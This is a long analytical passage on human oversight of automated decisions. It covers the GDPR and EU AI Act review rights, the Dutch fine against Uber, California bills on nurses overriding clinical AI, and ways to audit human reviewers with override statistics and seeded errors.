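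Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud, for example when a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The French authority's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because those with blocked accounts could not earn money through Uber. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the AP, Uber has since stopped both violations.

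Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports Uber's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, describes Uber's position slightly differently, saying that the company no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. Uber's current policies include human review and a way for drivers to contest a suspension.

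The 126 figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It does not measure how many drivers Uber suspended for suspected fraud, and a driver can lose several days' income from even a brief suspension. But the number of people affected is relevant to whether the fine is proportionate. PPC Land calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025; the legal maximum is 4%.

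Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the EDPB published its summary on 8 October 2026. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was being challenged.

Even if the courts uphold the fine, their ruling will not settle how much review is enough, because the AP found that nobody had reviewed these decisions. That harder question, which the Amsterdam court faced in 2023, would arise if an employer's managers approved every automated suspension in a few seconds.

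### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act places duties on the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it, even when a person makes the final decision. The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, determine access to public benefits or assist the police.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation matters because pairs of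 students who monitored the same simulator missed about as many events as students working alone.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them in areas such as credit or employment. The logs could later help a person who contests a decision to establish what the system recommended.

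Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It partly fills the gap in Article 22, because it covers decisions in which a professional took a meaningful part:

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including decisions by a person |
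| What the person can obtain | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | A clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Main limitation | Does not apply if human involvement was meaningful | Gives no right to a new decision |

An applicant refused by a careful loan officer could therefore learn how the AI contributed, but would need another legal rule to get the decision changed. Article 86 also leaves out most medical AI, which counts as high-risk under a different part of the Act. A woman whose radiologist missed a tumour after an AI rated her exam low-risk would usually have to rely on medical law instead.

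Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce. The Act requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. Providers also control only some of its causes. For example, a software company cannot stop a welfare office from giving each caseworker twice as many files as they can read. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act reflect research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable.

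The experiments support their objection. A regulator can check that a manual warns about automation bias, but cannot easily check whether a tired caseworker remembers the warning. Remembering it may not be enough either, since bad advice still influenced Skitka's students and the Joint Research Centre's recruiters after a warning. Article 26 may be easier to enforce, because a regulator can check staffing levels, training records and who has permission to change a result.

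Most of these duties do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the original date for systems in areas such as credit and employment was August 2026. For high-risk AI that is a safety component of another product, the duties apply from August 2028. Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues that the change only provides more time. Because of the delay, people who want to contest a decision must rely mainly on the GDPR for now.

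### Proposed and recent changes to the law

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would allow an organisation to decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would matter most for decisions linked to a contract. A person can now argue that a bank's automated refusal was not "necessary" because an employee could have handled the application, but the proposal would weaken that argument.

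Member states seem reluctant to accept the change. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the reform, reported in March that a draft compromise among national governments no longer included the proposal on Article 22. That draft was an early step in the negotiations, and PPC Land still described the text as "in flux" in August. The current Article 22 remains in force unless the EU amends it.

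Britain has already moved in the direction the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK's version of Article 22 and generally permits significant automated decisions, with stricter limits on those based on sensitive data. Organisations must give people information about a decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A bank therefore no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate a loan refusal that isn't based on sensitive data, but the borrower can still contest it.

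The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, although some states have passed laws on particular types of decision. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills to protect workers, including limits on the use of AI in firing people (CalMatters, *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded*, 2026).

### From a refused loan to a remedy

Suppose a woman in the EU applies online for a €9,000 loan to buy a van. No bank employee looks at her application. The bank's software rejects it within seconds because a credit agency has given her a low score. The agency has confused her with someone of the same name and added that person's unpaid debt of €1,200 to her file.

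She first needs to know that software made the decision. The GDPR requires the bank to tell her about solely automated decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. But the bank may put this in a long privacy notice, and its email may state only that it cannot offer her a loan. PPC Land reports that in a survey the AP published in April 2026, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in. If she does not know about this right either, she will probably apply to another bank, where the same score may count against her again.

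If she does ask for reasons, the answer has to be specific enough for her to use. Draft guidance from the AP distinguishes general explanations of how a system works from specific ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*. She could recognise the mistake if the bank's letter mentioned an unpaid debt of €1,200, but she would learn almost nothing from being told that the bank considers "payment history".

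*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, even though her score was good. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The credit agency therefore had to explain the procedure it had actually applied, including any mismatch between the real result and the one it had reported to her, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*.

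The agency does not have to publish its algorithm. If it claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the interests of both sides, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. A company therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method secret. But this process takes time, and the seller of the van may not wait for the outcome.

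The woman gets a letter from the creditor confirming that the debt is not hers. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU research project, advises reviewers to assess all relevant data, including anything the person adds. The letter will not help her if the complaint form does not accept documents, or if the reviewer can see the letter but cannot change the data behind the score. The correction also has to reach the credit agency, because if the bank corrects only its own records, the next lender will receive the same wrong score.

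Someone at the bank then has to consider the application from the start. Article 22 requires human intervention but does not specify what the reviewer should see first. A reviewer who sees "refused" above a low score may look for reasons to confirm the refusal. One who reruns the software on the uncorrected data will get the same result. The bank could instead ask the reviewer to assess her income, her debts and the letter before seeing the score. Experimental results are mixed on how well this protects against wrong advice, but it would at least create a record of the reviewer's own judgment.

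Contesting the decision does not guarantee her a loan. The reviewer may find that her income is too low even without the debt, and a refusal for that reason could be correct. If the debt was the only problem, a full remedy would be a corrected file and a loan on the terms she should have received. The GDPR generally gives the bank a month to respond to her request, which it can extend by two more months if the request is complex, so the van may be gone before she gets an answer.

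If the bank still refuses, she can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for any damage. But this can take years. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The French human rights organisation complained about Uber on the drivers' behalf in 2020, and the resulting fine was still under appeal in October 2026.

Few wrong refusals may be corrected, because each step towards a remedy depends on the one before. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 people, 60 of them know about their right to human intervention, and a quarter of those use it. If reviewers correct two-thirds of these 15 refusals, 90 of the original 100 still stand. Perfect reviewers would correct only five more. The bank could help many of the others by treating each successful contest as a possible sign of a wider fault. For example, if a credit agency had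 confused the files of two people who shared a name, the bank could ask it to look for other people affected by the same error.

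## The professional's right to override

Someone whose bank has refused them a loan needs a reviewer who can override the software's score. Staff need the same power to stop a wrong suggestion before it harms anyone. They have it only if the software lets them change the result, their employer permits it, and they can do it without risking their jobs.

Suppose a hospital's software gives a patient a high sepsis score, but the nurse at the bedside thinks the score is wrong. The nurse may be unable to override it because the software has no button to dismiss it, or because hospital policy requires nurses to act on every high score. Even a nurse who has the button and the authority to use it may follow the score because a manager criticises every dismissal. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems have both a way to override them and the authority to do so. In California,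 much of the argument in 2026 was about whether employers could punish professionals for overriding AI.

### What AB 2575 would have done

AB 2575 was a bill by California State Assembly member Liz Ortega, co-sponsored by two labour organisations. It covered AI systems that help health workers decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

As it stood in April 2026, California's AB 2575 would have required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell staff about the AI systems they used. According to *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis for members of the California Assembly, the notice would have had to tell workers who provide direct patient care that they could override a system if they judged it appropriate for the patient, or necessary to comply with the law or meet the standard of care, the level of care the law expects of a competent professional. They would also have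 had to stay within their scope of practice, the tasks their licence or role allows. For example, a nurse could have checked a patient more often than the AI advised, but could not have prescribed a drug that only doctors may prescribe.

Amendments in June removed the notice about overriding (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026). The amended bill would instead have given staff a right to request a list of the AI systems in use and information about each. The final version, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), dropped this right too. The bill failed in the Senate on 28 August (LegiScan, *CA AB2575*, 2026). Eighteen senators voted for it and ten against, but it needed 21 votes, a majority of all 40 senators. Both houses passed the final version on 31 August.

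That version, reported in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), kept a ban on retaliation and a rule about liability. An employer could not punish a worker "based solely on" overriding an AI system or relying on it. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. The commissioner could investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or sue the employer.

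Under the bill, workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to accept an AI system's output or barred them from overriding it. An employer could not have used such a policy to justify discipline, so the bill gave workers some authority to override even without the notice.

The liability rule applied to lawsuits over harm that an AI system had allegedly caused. The companies that developed the system and the hospitals that used it could not have escaped liability by arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was a "superseding cause". A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the causal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm.

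### The nurses' case

The California Nurses Association, one of the co-sponsors, argued that employers choose the AI and then pressure workers to follow it. In its fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026), it warned that workers who depart from the AI's guidance may fear discipline, poor performance ratings or a heavier workload. Hospitals often give workers little information about how a system works, so they cannot judge when to trust it. If a patient is harmed, the developer and the hospital can blame the worker who failed to step in.

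The argument about punishment is sound, because a hospital that relies on nurses to catch the AI's errors weakens that safeguard if it punishes them for disagreeing with the AI. But it is harder to establish how often this happens. The fact sheet mentions surveys in which nurses and other clinicians described pressure to follow automated outputs, but it gives no figures and gives a reference for only one survey, from National Nurses United, the national union to which the association belongs. The Polish job centres and the Joint Research Centre's interviews show that such pressure exists in other fields.

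Clinicians do not always seem to feel this pressure, since they dismissed nearly all the drug-allergy alerts in one set of hospital records. But a doctor who dismisses a routine drug alert is in a different position from a nurse who departs from a hospital-wide protocol, so we can infer little from these records about whether nurses feel free to do so.

The final bill might not have removed all the pressure nurses described. The fact sheet includes complaints about software that sets staffing levels and monitors productivity. But the bill covered only systems that help with clinical decisions, so a nurse who objected to an automated workload assignment might have had no protection.

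### The hospitals' case and the veto

The opponents included the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, the California Hospital Association and the state's Chamber of Commerce, as the California Assembly lists them. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators dated 18 August, the coalition objected that:

- workers could override an AI system without review or supervision, and could ignore information that might save a patient's life;
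- employers could face liability if they responded to a mistaken override with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's decisions;
- hospitals would have to fill in disclosure forms designed for modern AI even for much older software;
- the cost of compliance would fall hardest on hospitals and clinics with the least money.

The last-minute amendments removed the disclosure rules in response to the complaint about disclosure forms. This also reduced the cost, although hospitals could still have faced complaints and lawsuits.

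The complaint about review was partly right. After the veto, the association's bill tracker, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, described the bill as prohibiting a hospital from acting against a worker even when a patient was harmed. The final text was narrower, banning retaliation based *solely* on an override and still allowing a hospital to discipline a worker whose care fell below the required standard.

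It can be hard to tell whether a professional was disciplined for poor care or for overriding the AI. Suppose a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis alert, the patient dies, and the hospital disciplines the nurse. The hospital would say the discipline was for poor care, and the nurse would say it was for the override. A hospital that expected this dispute might avoid reviewing some overrides, including those from which its staff could learn most.

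In July the association had also argued, in *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". If so, a right to override would have added little to that authority, and the disagreement was about whether employers could penalise clinicians for using it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Azra Bihorac's commentary *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), he objected in his veto message that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The message did not discuss the liability rule, so his view of it is unknown.

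The bill's final text was meant to avoid this problem. It did not require the commissioner to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and it allowed the commissioner to consider evidence that the employer had another reason for its action. But in the sepsis example, the commissioner could hardly decide whether poor care was the real reason without forming some view of the care. Newsom's objection therefore has force, but it concerns who would decide, not whether to protect workers. A future bill could send the clinical question to a licensing board or a panel of clinicians before the commissioner ruled on retaliation.

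National Nurses United responded in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence". That overstates the effect of the veto, which left existing law unchanged but kept nurses from getting the new protection.

### What AB 1979 and SB 1120 require

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association also sponsored. It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. Bihorac adds that the act bars AI from independently performing tasks legally reserved for licensed professionals and extends medical confidentiality rules to health chatbots.

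The phrase "reasonable steps" is vague. An override button and a written policy might be enough for some systems. For others, a facility might also need to give staff time to examine the patient and information about the AI's known weaknesses. An earlier, more concrete proposal would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on an AI system's output, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. But that rule would also have been hard to enforce, since a clinician who glances at the patient's record and then follows the AI has arguably used more than its output.

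AB 1979 also protects fewer people than AB 2575 would have. It covers licensed professionals, whereas AB 2575 covered any worker who provides direct patient care.

| | Authority to override | Protection from punishment | Liability of developers and hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2575, April version | Yes, and employers had to tell staff | No retaliation solely for overriding or relying on AI | They could not escape it by pointing to a worker's failure to override |
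| AB 2575, final version (vetoed) | Indirect: employers could not justify discipline by a rule against overriding | Same as in April | Same as in April |
| AB 1979 (signed) | Facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve professional judgment | None specifically for overriding | No change |

Another law that Newsom signed that day prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss workers of any kind, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A hospital therefore could not let software automatically discipline nurses who often override it. But the law does not by itself stop a manager from making the same decision after looking at how often a nurse overrides the software.

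California's SB 1120, which Governor Newsom signed in 2024, goes further than protecting professional judgment by prohibiting state-regulated health plans and disability insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary. A licensed physician or another licensed health professional must make that decision, according to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024). Insurers that use AI to review requests for care must also meet standards for fairness and for considering each patient individually.

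Under SB 1120, an insurer cannot refuse treatment as unnecessary just because an algorithm rated it so. But the reporting on Cigna suggests that a doctor can sign a decision without exercising judgment. Reserving the decision for a doctor does not give that doctor enough time to make it, or protection from an employer who expects agreement with the algorithm. The requirement to consider patients individually may help more, if regulators check how doctors reach their decisions.

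Requiring a professional in every case also has a drawback. Newsom vetoed another bill, SB 903, that would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Bihorac reports that Newsom objected to the bill's breadth, including its requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. His objection is reasonable for routine cases that AI handles well, where human review may lower accuracy.

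### Protection through union contracts

Workers can also negotiate protection with their employer. On 26 October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract covering about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners. It includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, intended to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). Staffing was the main dispute, and 99% of the nurses who voted had authorised a strike.

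Staffing matters for overrides because a nurse with too many patients has no time to check an AI's score. If a hospital cuts staff because AI is monitoring the patients, it also reduces the chance that anyone will notice the AI's mistakes. An agreement that covers both staffing and the right to override therefore makes more sense than one that covers only the right to override.

A clause on clinical judgment would protect nurses better if it specified whether an override can count against them in a performance review, who examines disputed overrides, and what information about the AI they can obtain. Union contracts commonly send disputes to an arbitrator, and the two sides could avoid Newsom's objection to AB 2575 by agreeing to choose one with clinical expertise. But a contract protects only the staff it covers, and only while it is in force. The one at Allegheny General runs until October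 2029, and nurses at hospitals without a union have no such agreement.

### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A professional whose employer does not punish overrides can still face a lawsuit or a licensing board. Clinicians can be blamed for following wrong advice, because they should have used their own judgment, and for rejecting correct advice, because the right answer was on the screen.

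A simple calculation shows how this could affect their decisions. Let *w* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *F* the blame for following wrong advice and *R* the blame for rejecting right advice. A clinician who cared only about avoiding blame would override when *w* × *F* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *R*, or equivalently when

*w* > *R* ÷ (*F* + *R*).

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice bring equal blame, a clinician who wants to minimize blame overrides the AI whenever its suggestion is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting right advice brings three times as much blame as following wrong advice, the clinician overrides only when they think the AI is at least 75% likely to be wrong. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame as rejecting right advice, that threshold falls to 25%.

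The same formula gives the best decision for the patient if *F* and *R* stand for harm instead of blame. If dismissing a correct sepsis alert does nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, a doctor should dismiss an alert only when at least 90% sure that it is false. On that assumption, a doctor who knew nothing else about the patient should act on an alert from the Epic Sepsis Model, even though 88% of its alerts were false.

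Clinicians' decisions therefore depend on the balance between blame for overriding AI and blame for following it. If that balance matches the harm to patients, clinicians who protect themselves also protect their patients. AB 2575 was sensible in this respect because it banned retaliation both for overriding AI and for relying on it. A law that protected only overrides would have made rejecting advice safer for workers, even when following it was safer for patients.

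The bill would have done less about lawsuits against individual clinicians, because its liability rule did not apply to malpractice cases against licensed professionals who provide direct patient care. The rule concerned developers and hospitals. California law already bars them from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that a person should have stopped it.

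Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the correct dose and a tired nurse gives it. Under AB 2575, the developer could not have used the nurse's mistake to escape liability altogether. The developer could still have shown that it had warned the hospital about the system's limits, or argued that the nurse or hospital shared the fault.

The experiments on wrong advice support this approach because they show that even experienced professionals often accept wrong suggestions. A developer can therefore expect some users to miss its system's errors. Courts generally treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was highly unusual, so the defence might often fail under existing law. In that case, the bill would have changed less than either side suggested, and its clearest benefit would have been to settle the point before a trial. The hospitals' coalition warned that the added liability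 could make employers reconsider useful systems, which would be a loss if the systems prevented more harm than they caused.

### When protection leads to worse decisions

A right to override protects patients only if professionals use it well, and they often don't. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse when they overrode the algorithm. If other professionals are like them, protecting overrides could lead to more mistakes.

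Protection from punishment would mainly add overrides that professionals are unsure about, since they are more likely to risk punishment when they are certain. Suppose nurses who fear punishment override the AI only when they are at least 75% sure it is wrong, and protection lowers that threshold to 50%. If their confidence in the additional overrides is justified and spread evenly between 50% and 75%, about 62 of every 100 will be right and 38 wrong. If wrongly overriding the AI does as much harm as wrongly following it, patients will be better off overall, but they will be worse off if the nurses are overconfident and only 40 of the 100 are right.

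Whether doctors' overrides do more good than harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the intensive care experiment, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. If stopping a safe recommendation is always a mistake, and does as much harm as accepting an unsafe one, review at those rates helps only when more than about 26% of recommendations are unsafe. Both assumptions are too harsh on the doctors, because the best dose is often unknown and an unsafe dose can kill. Still, few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong that often. With a better system, free use of overrides could do more harm than good unless doctors became more selective.

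One reply is that overrides are a form of insurance against a system that suddenly fails, as the child-welfare score in Allegheny County did. Take the reviewer from the earlier examples, who corrects 40% of wrong suggestions and spoils 5% of right ones, and suppose there are 1,000 cases a month:

| | Errors corrected | Right suggestions spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month, 5% of suggestions wrong | 20 | 47.5 | −27.5 |
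| Faulty month, 40% of suggestions wrong | 160 | 30 | +130 |

One faulty month a year would not make up for the 302.5 correct decisions lost to overrides in the other eleven, but three faulty months would make up for the losses in the other nine. The right to override is much more valuable if someone notices that the reviewer's overrides have jumped from about 68 to 190 in a month and has the fault repaired.

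The evidence on bad overrides is a good reason to give some overrides less weight than others, but not to punish the people who make them. Punishment also discourages correct overrides and makes staff less likely to report that a system seems to be failing.

### Rules for better overrides

A second opinion can stop some bad overrides before they take effect. California's legislature included such a check in AB 858, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2022. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022), hospital workers could have overridden health technology or clinical guidelines in the patient's interest, but only with the approval of the patient's physician. The bill would have banned retaliation against workers for requesting or discussing an override, but not for the override itself, and the Labor Commissioner could not have ruled on complaints about one.

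This design would have avoided much of the dispute over AB 2575, because a physician would have made the clinical judgment before anyone acted. It also fits the finding that less experienced intensive care doctors often asked for a senior opinion. But it offers little help to a nurse who cannot reach the physician in an emergency. It is also a weaker check if the physician sees the AI's suggestion first, since the same wrong advice may influence both the nurse and the physician. The physician could instead hear the nurse's account of the patient before looking at the suggestion.

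A hospital could require a second opinion only for overrides that might do serious harm. If an AI rates a patient low-risk, a nurse could still check on the patient more often without asking anyone, since a mistake would waste only a few minutes. The nurse would need to consult a colleague before dismissing a sepsis alert, because a mistake could kill the patient. Other professions could draw a similar line. For example, a caseworker could request another document without approval but need a second signature to stop someone's benefits against the system's advice.

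Recorded reasons can help a reviewer tell a considered override from a careless one. For example, "already receiving antibiotics for sepsis" explains why a nurse dismissed an accurate alert far better than "not needed" does. A reason written at the time would also be useful in a lawsuit, because it would show what the clinician knew before the outcome was clear. If only overrides require a reason, accepting becomes the easier choice, so an organisation could also ask for a short reason in a random sample of accepted suggestions.

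Employers could also judge a professional's overrides as a group. Even people with good judgment sometimes override wrongly, so a single wrong override is weak evidence about the person. If wrongly overriding a suggestion does as much harm as wrongly accepting one, a nurse's overrides help patients on balance when more than half are right. A nurse whose overrides are right 60% of the time still has a 37% chance of being right in half or fewer of the next 10, so a manager who judged nurses on 10 overrides would often criticise a good one. Over 50 overrides, that chance falls to about 10%.

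A hospital would still have to act immediately on a single override that no competent nurse would make. For other overrides, it could look for patterns, such as a nurse who often dismisses correct alerts for one type of patient, and respond with training before discipline. If many nurses override the same type of suggestion, the software or the hospital's protocol may be at fault. A hospital that waits for patterns would take longer to identify a careless nurse, and it may never have enough cases to judge someone who rarely overrides. But waiting would let hospitals learn from bad overrides, as the opponents of AB 2575 wanted, without making nurses afraid each time they disagree with the AI.

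## How to check that human review works

A hospital that looks for patterns in its nurses' overrides is already testing its human review. Many laws require review without requiring any such test. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some rely on officials' discretion to override it, and some demand "meaningful" oversight.

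Green argues that policies requiring human oversight have two flaws. They rest on the assumption that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, which most of the evidence contradicts. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. And because the policies seem to provide a safeguard, they make poor systems look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame for errors to the staff who use them. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty match, the investigators were blamed by both the three companies behind the system and the police chief, who had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

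A 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court shows how reliance on human judgment can become circular. The court let judges consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that changes none.

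Green would make institutions prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the algorithm is trustworthy. It would then test how people use the algorithm, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the results before the agency could adopt the system, and the agency would have to monitor it afterwards.

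One reply is that better design could make oversight work. Green calls this an open question and considers some remedies promising, such as having people decide before they see the suggestion, but doubts that design can fully solve the problem. This is partly because of what Bainbridge called the "impossible task" of supervising a system that outperforms its supervisor. Green adds that perfect reviewers could not justify a system that is unjust even when accurate, as critics believe police facial recognition is. Testing reviewers cannot resolve that objection, because it concerns whether to use the system at all.

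The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis but still thinks oversight can be useful if organisations structure it carefully. For example, benefits software could refer a case to a caseworker when a claimant's declared income conflicts with their income records.

Green's evidence also varies more than the conclusion suggests. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and Swedish radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it. This variation supports Green's proposal to test each system where people use it. But Green would leave most decisions to people alone until research shows that an algorithm helps. Unaided people make mistakes too, so a fair test would also measure how well they do without the algorithm.

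### What each measure shows

Organisations already record some of what they need to judge their reviewers, but each measure leaves something out.

| Measure | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers depart from the AI, and any sudden change | Whether they were right to |
| Time per case | Reviews too short to be real | What the reviewer did with the time |
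| Accuracy of overrides | Whether review improves on the AI alone, if there are two possible answers | Errors that reviewers accepted |
| Accuracy of acceptances | How many errors get through | Whether the reviewer or the AI deserves the credit |
| Reversals on appeal | Some of the errors that harmed people | Errors that nobody contested |

Green notes that guidance from European and British regulators treats very frequent agreement with software as a sign that the software is really deciding. That is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but a low override rate can also mean that the system is good. Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 cases and override 2% of suggestions:

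| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 15 | 100 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Overrides that were right | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 3 | 88 |
| Share of wrong suggestions caught | 80% | 12% |

Office A has a good system and attentive reviewers, while Office B has a poor system and reviewers who miss most of its errors. Both have the same override rate, and 60% of the overrides in each are correct. A manager who demanded more overrides from both would probably make Office A's decisions worse, because only three wrong suggestions remain uncorrected there.

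The accuracy of acceptances does differ between the offices, at 99.7% in Office A and 91% in Office B. But a reviewer in Office A who accepted every suggestion without reading it would still be right 98.5% of the time. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, an organisation has to see what they do when the suggestion is wrong.

If reviewers record a decision before they see the AI's, two more measures are possible. Campagner and colleagues list both among existing measures of reliance. The first is how often reviewers switched to the AI's decision when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own decision when they were right and the AI was wrong. A low rate on the first suggests under-reliance, and a low rate on the second suggests over-reliance.

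### Seeded errors

A good system makes few errors, so collecting enough of them to test reviewers could take months. An organisation can instead insert seeded errors, which are cases where it knows the suggestion is wrong.

Airports have long tested their security screeners in a similar way. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to flag it. The software then tells the screener that the threat was fake, and the screener checks the bag again with the added image removed. Managers learn how often screeners catch threats that are very rare in real luggage, and screeners get feedback they almost never get from their ordinary work.

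The method is harder to use in an office or a hospital. An X-ray image takes seconds to inspect, but a convincing test file for a benefits claim needs payslips, letters and a history that fit together. The airport test also measures how well people search, whereas a test of automation bias has to measure whether they still search when software has already given an answer.

Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes. The experiments with clinicians suggest that blatant errors are easier to catch, so a test with only those would overstate how well reviewers perform. Some seeded errors should be omissions, such as a low-risk rating on an exam that shows a tumour.

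Reviewers behave differently if they recognise a test. An old date or a missing phone number can reveal that a case was seeded. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded cases, including all 10 that they recognised as tests. Their catch rate is 60% overall, but only 50% on the 40 cases they didn't recognise. The organisation can ask reviewers afterwards which cases they suspected, and check whether they spent unusually long on the seeded ones. Telling staff about the tests is fair and may make them more careful, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the testing continues.

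An error seeded to test reviewers must never affect a decision about a real person. The safest test cases use invented people or copies of closed cases, and the software should block any letter, payment or prescription that results from them. For urgent care, a simulation is safer. A hospital should not put a false sepsis alert on a real patient's record, because even a nurse who spots the error loses time with other patients.

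### A worked audit

Suppose a benefits agency plants 50 wrong suggestions among its caseworkers' ordinary cases, and the caseworkers catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 72%. If 10 caseworkers took part, each saw about five planted errors, far too few to judge anyone individually.

To estimate how often caseworkers override correct suggestions, which the catch rate does not measure, the agency takes a random sample of 400 ordinary cases. Experienced colleagues decide each case again without seeing the AI's suggestion or the first caseworker's decision. By their judgment, the AI was right in 380 cases and wrong in 20. The caseworkers had overridden 19 of the 380 correct suggestions, or 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%.

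The caseworkers are therefore 12 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to spoil a right one (60% ÷ 5%). Since the AI is right 95% of the time, their overrides improve accuracy only if this ratio exceeds 19 (95% ÷ 5%). In 1,000 cases, they would correct 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions and spoil 47.5 of the 950 right ones, a net loss of 17.5 correct decisions.

Even with a catch rate of 72%, the top of the interval, the caseworkers would correct only 36 errors. Given the uncertainty in all three rates, the net effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 43 correct decisions per 1,000 to a gain of about 8. The review probably does harm, but the audit cannot rule out a small benefit.

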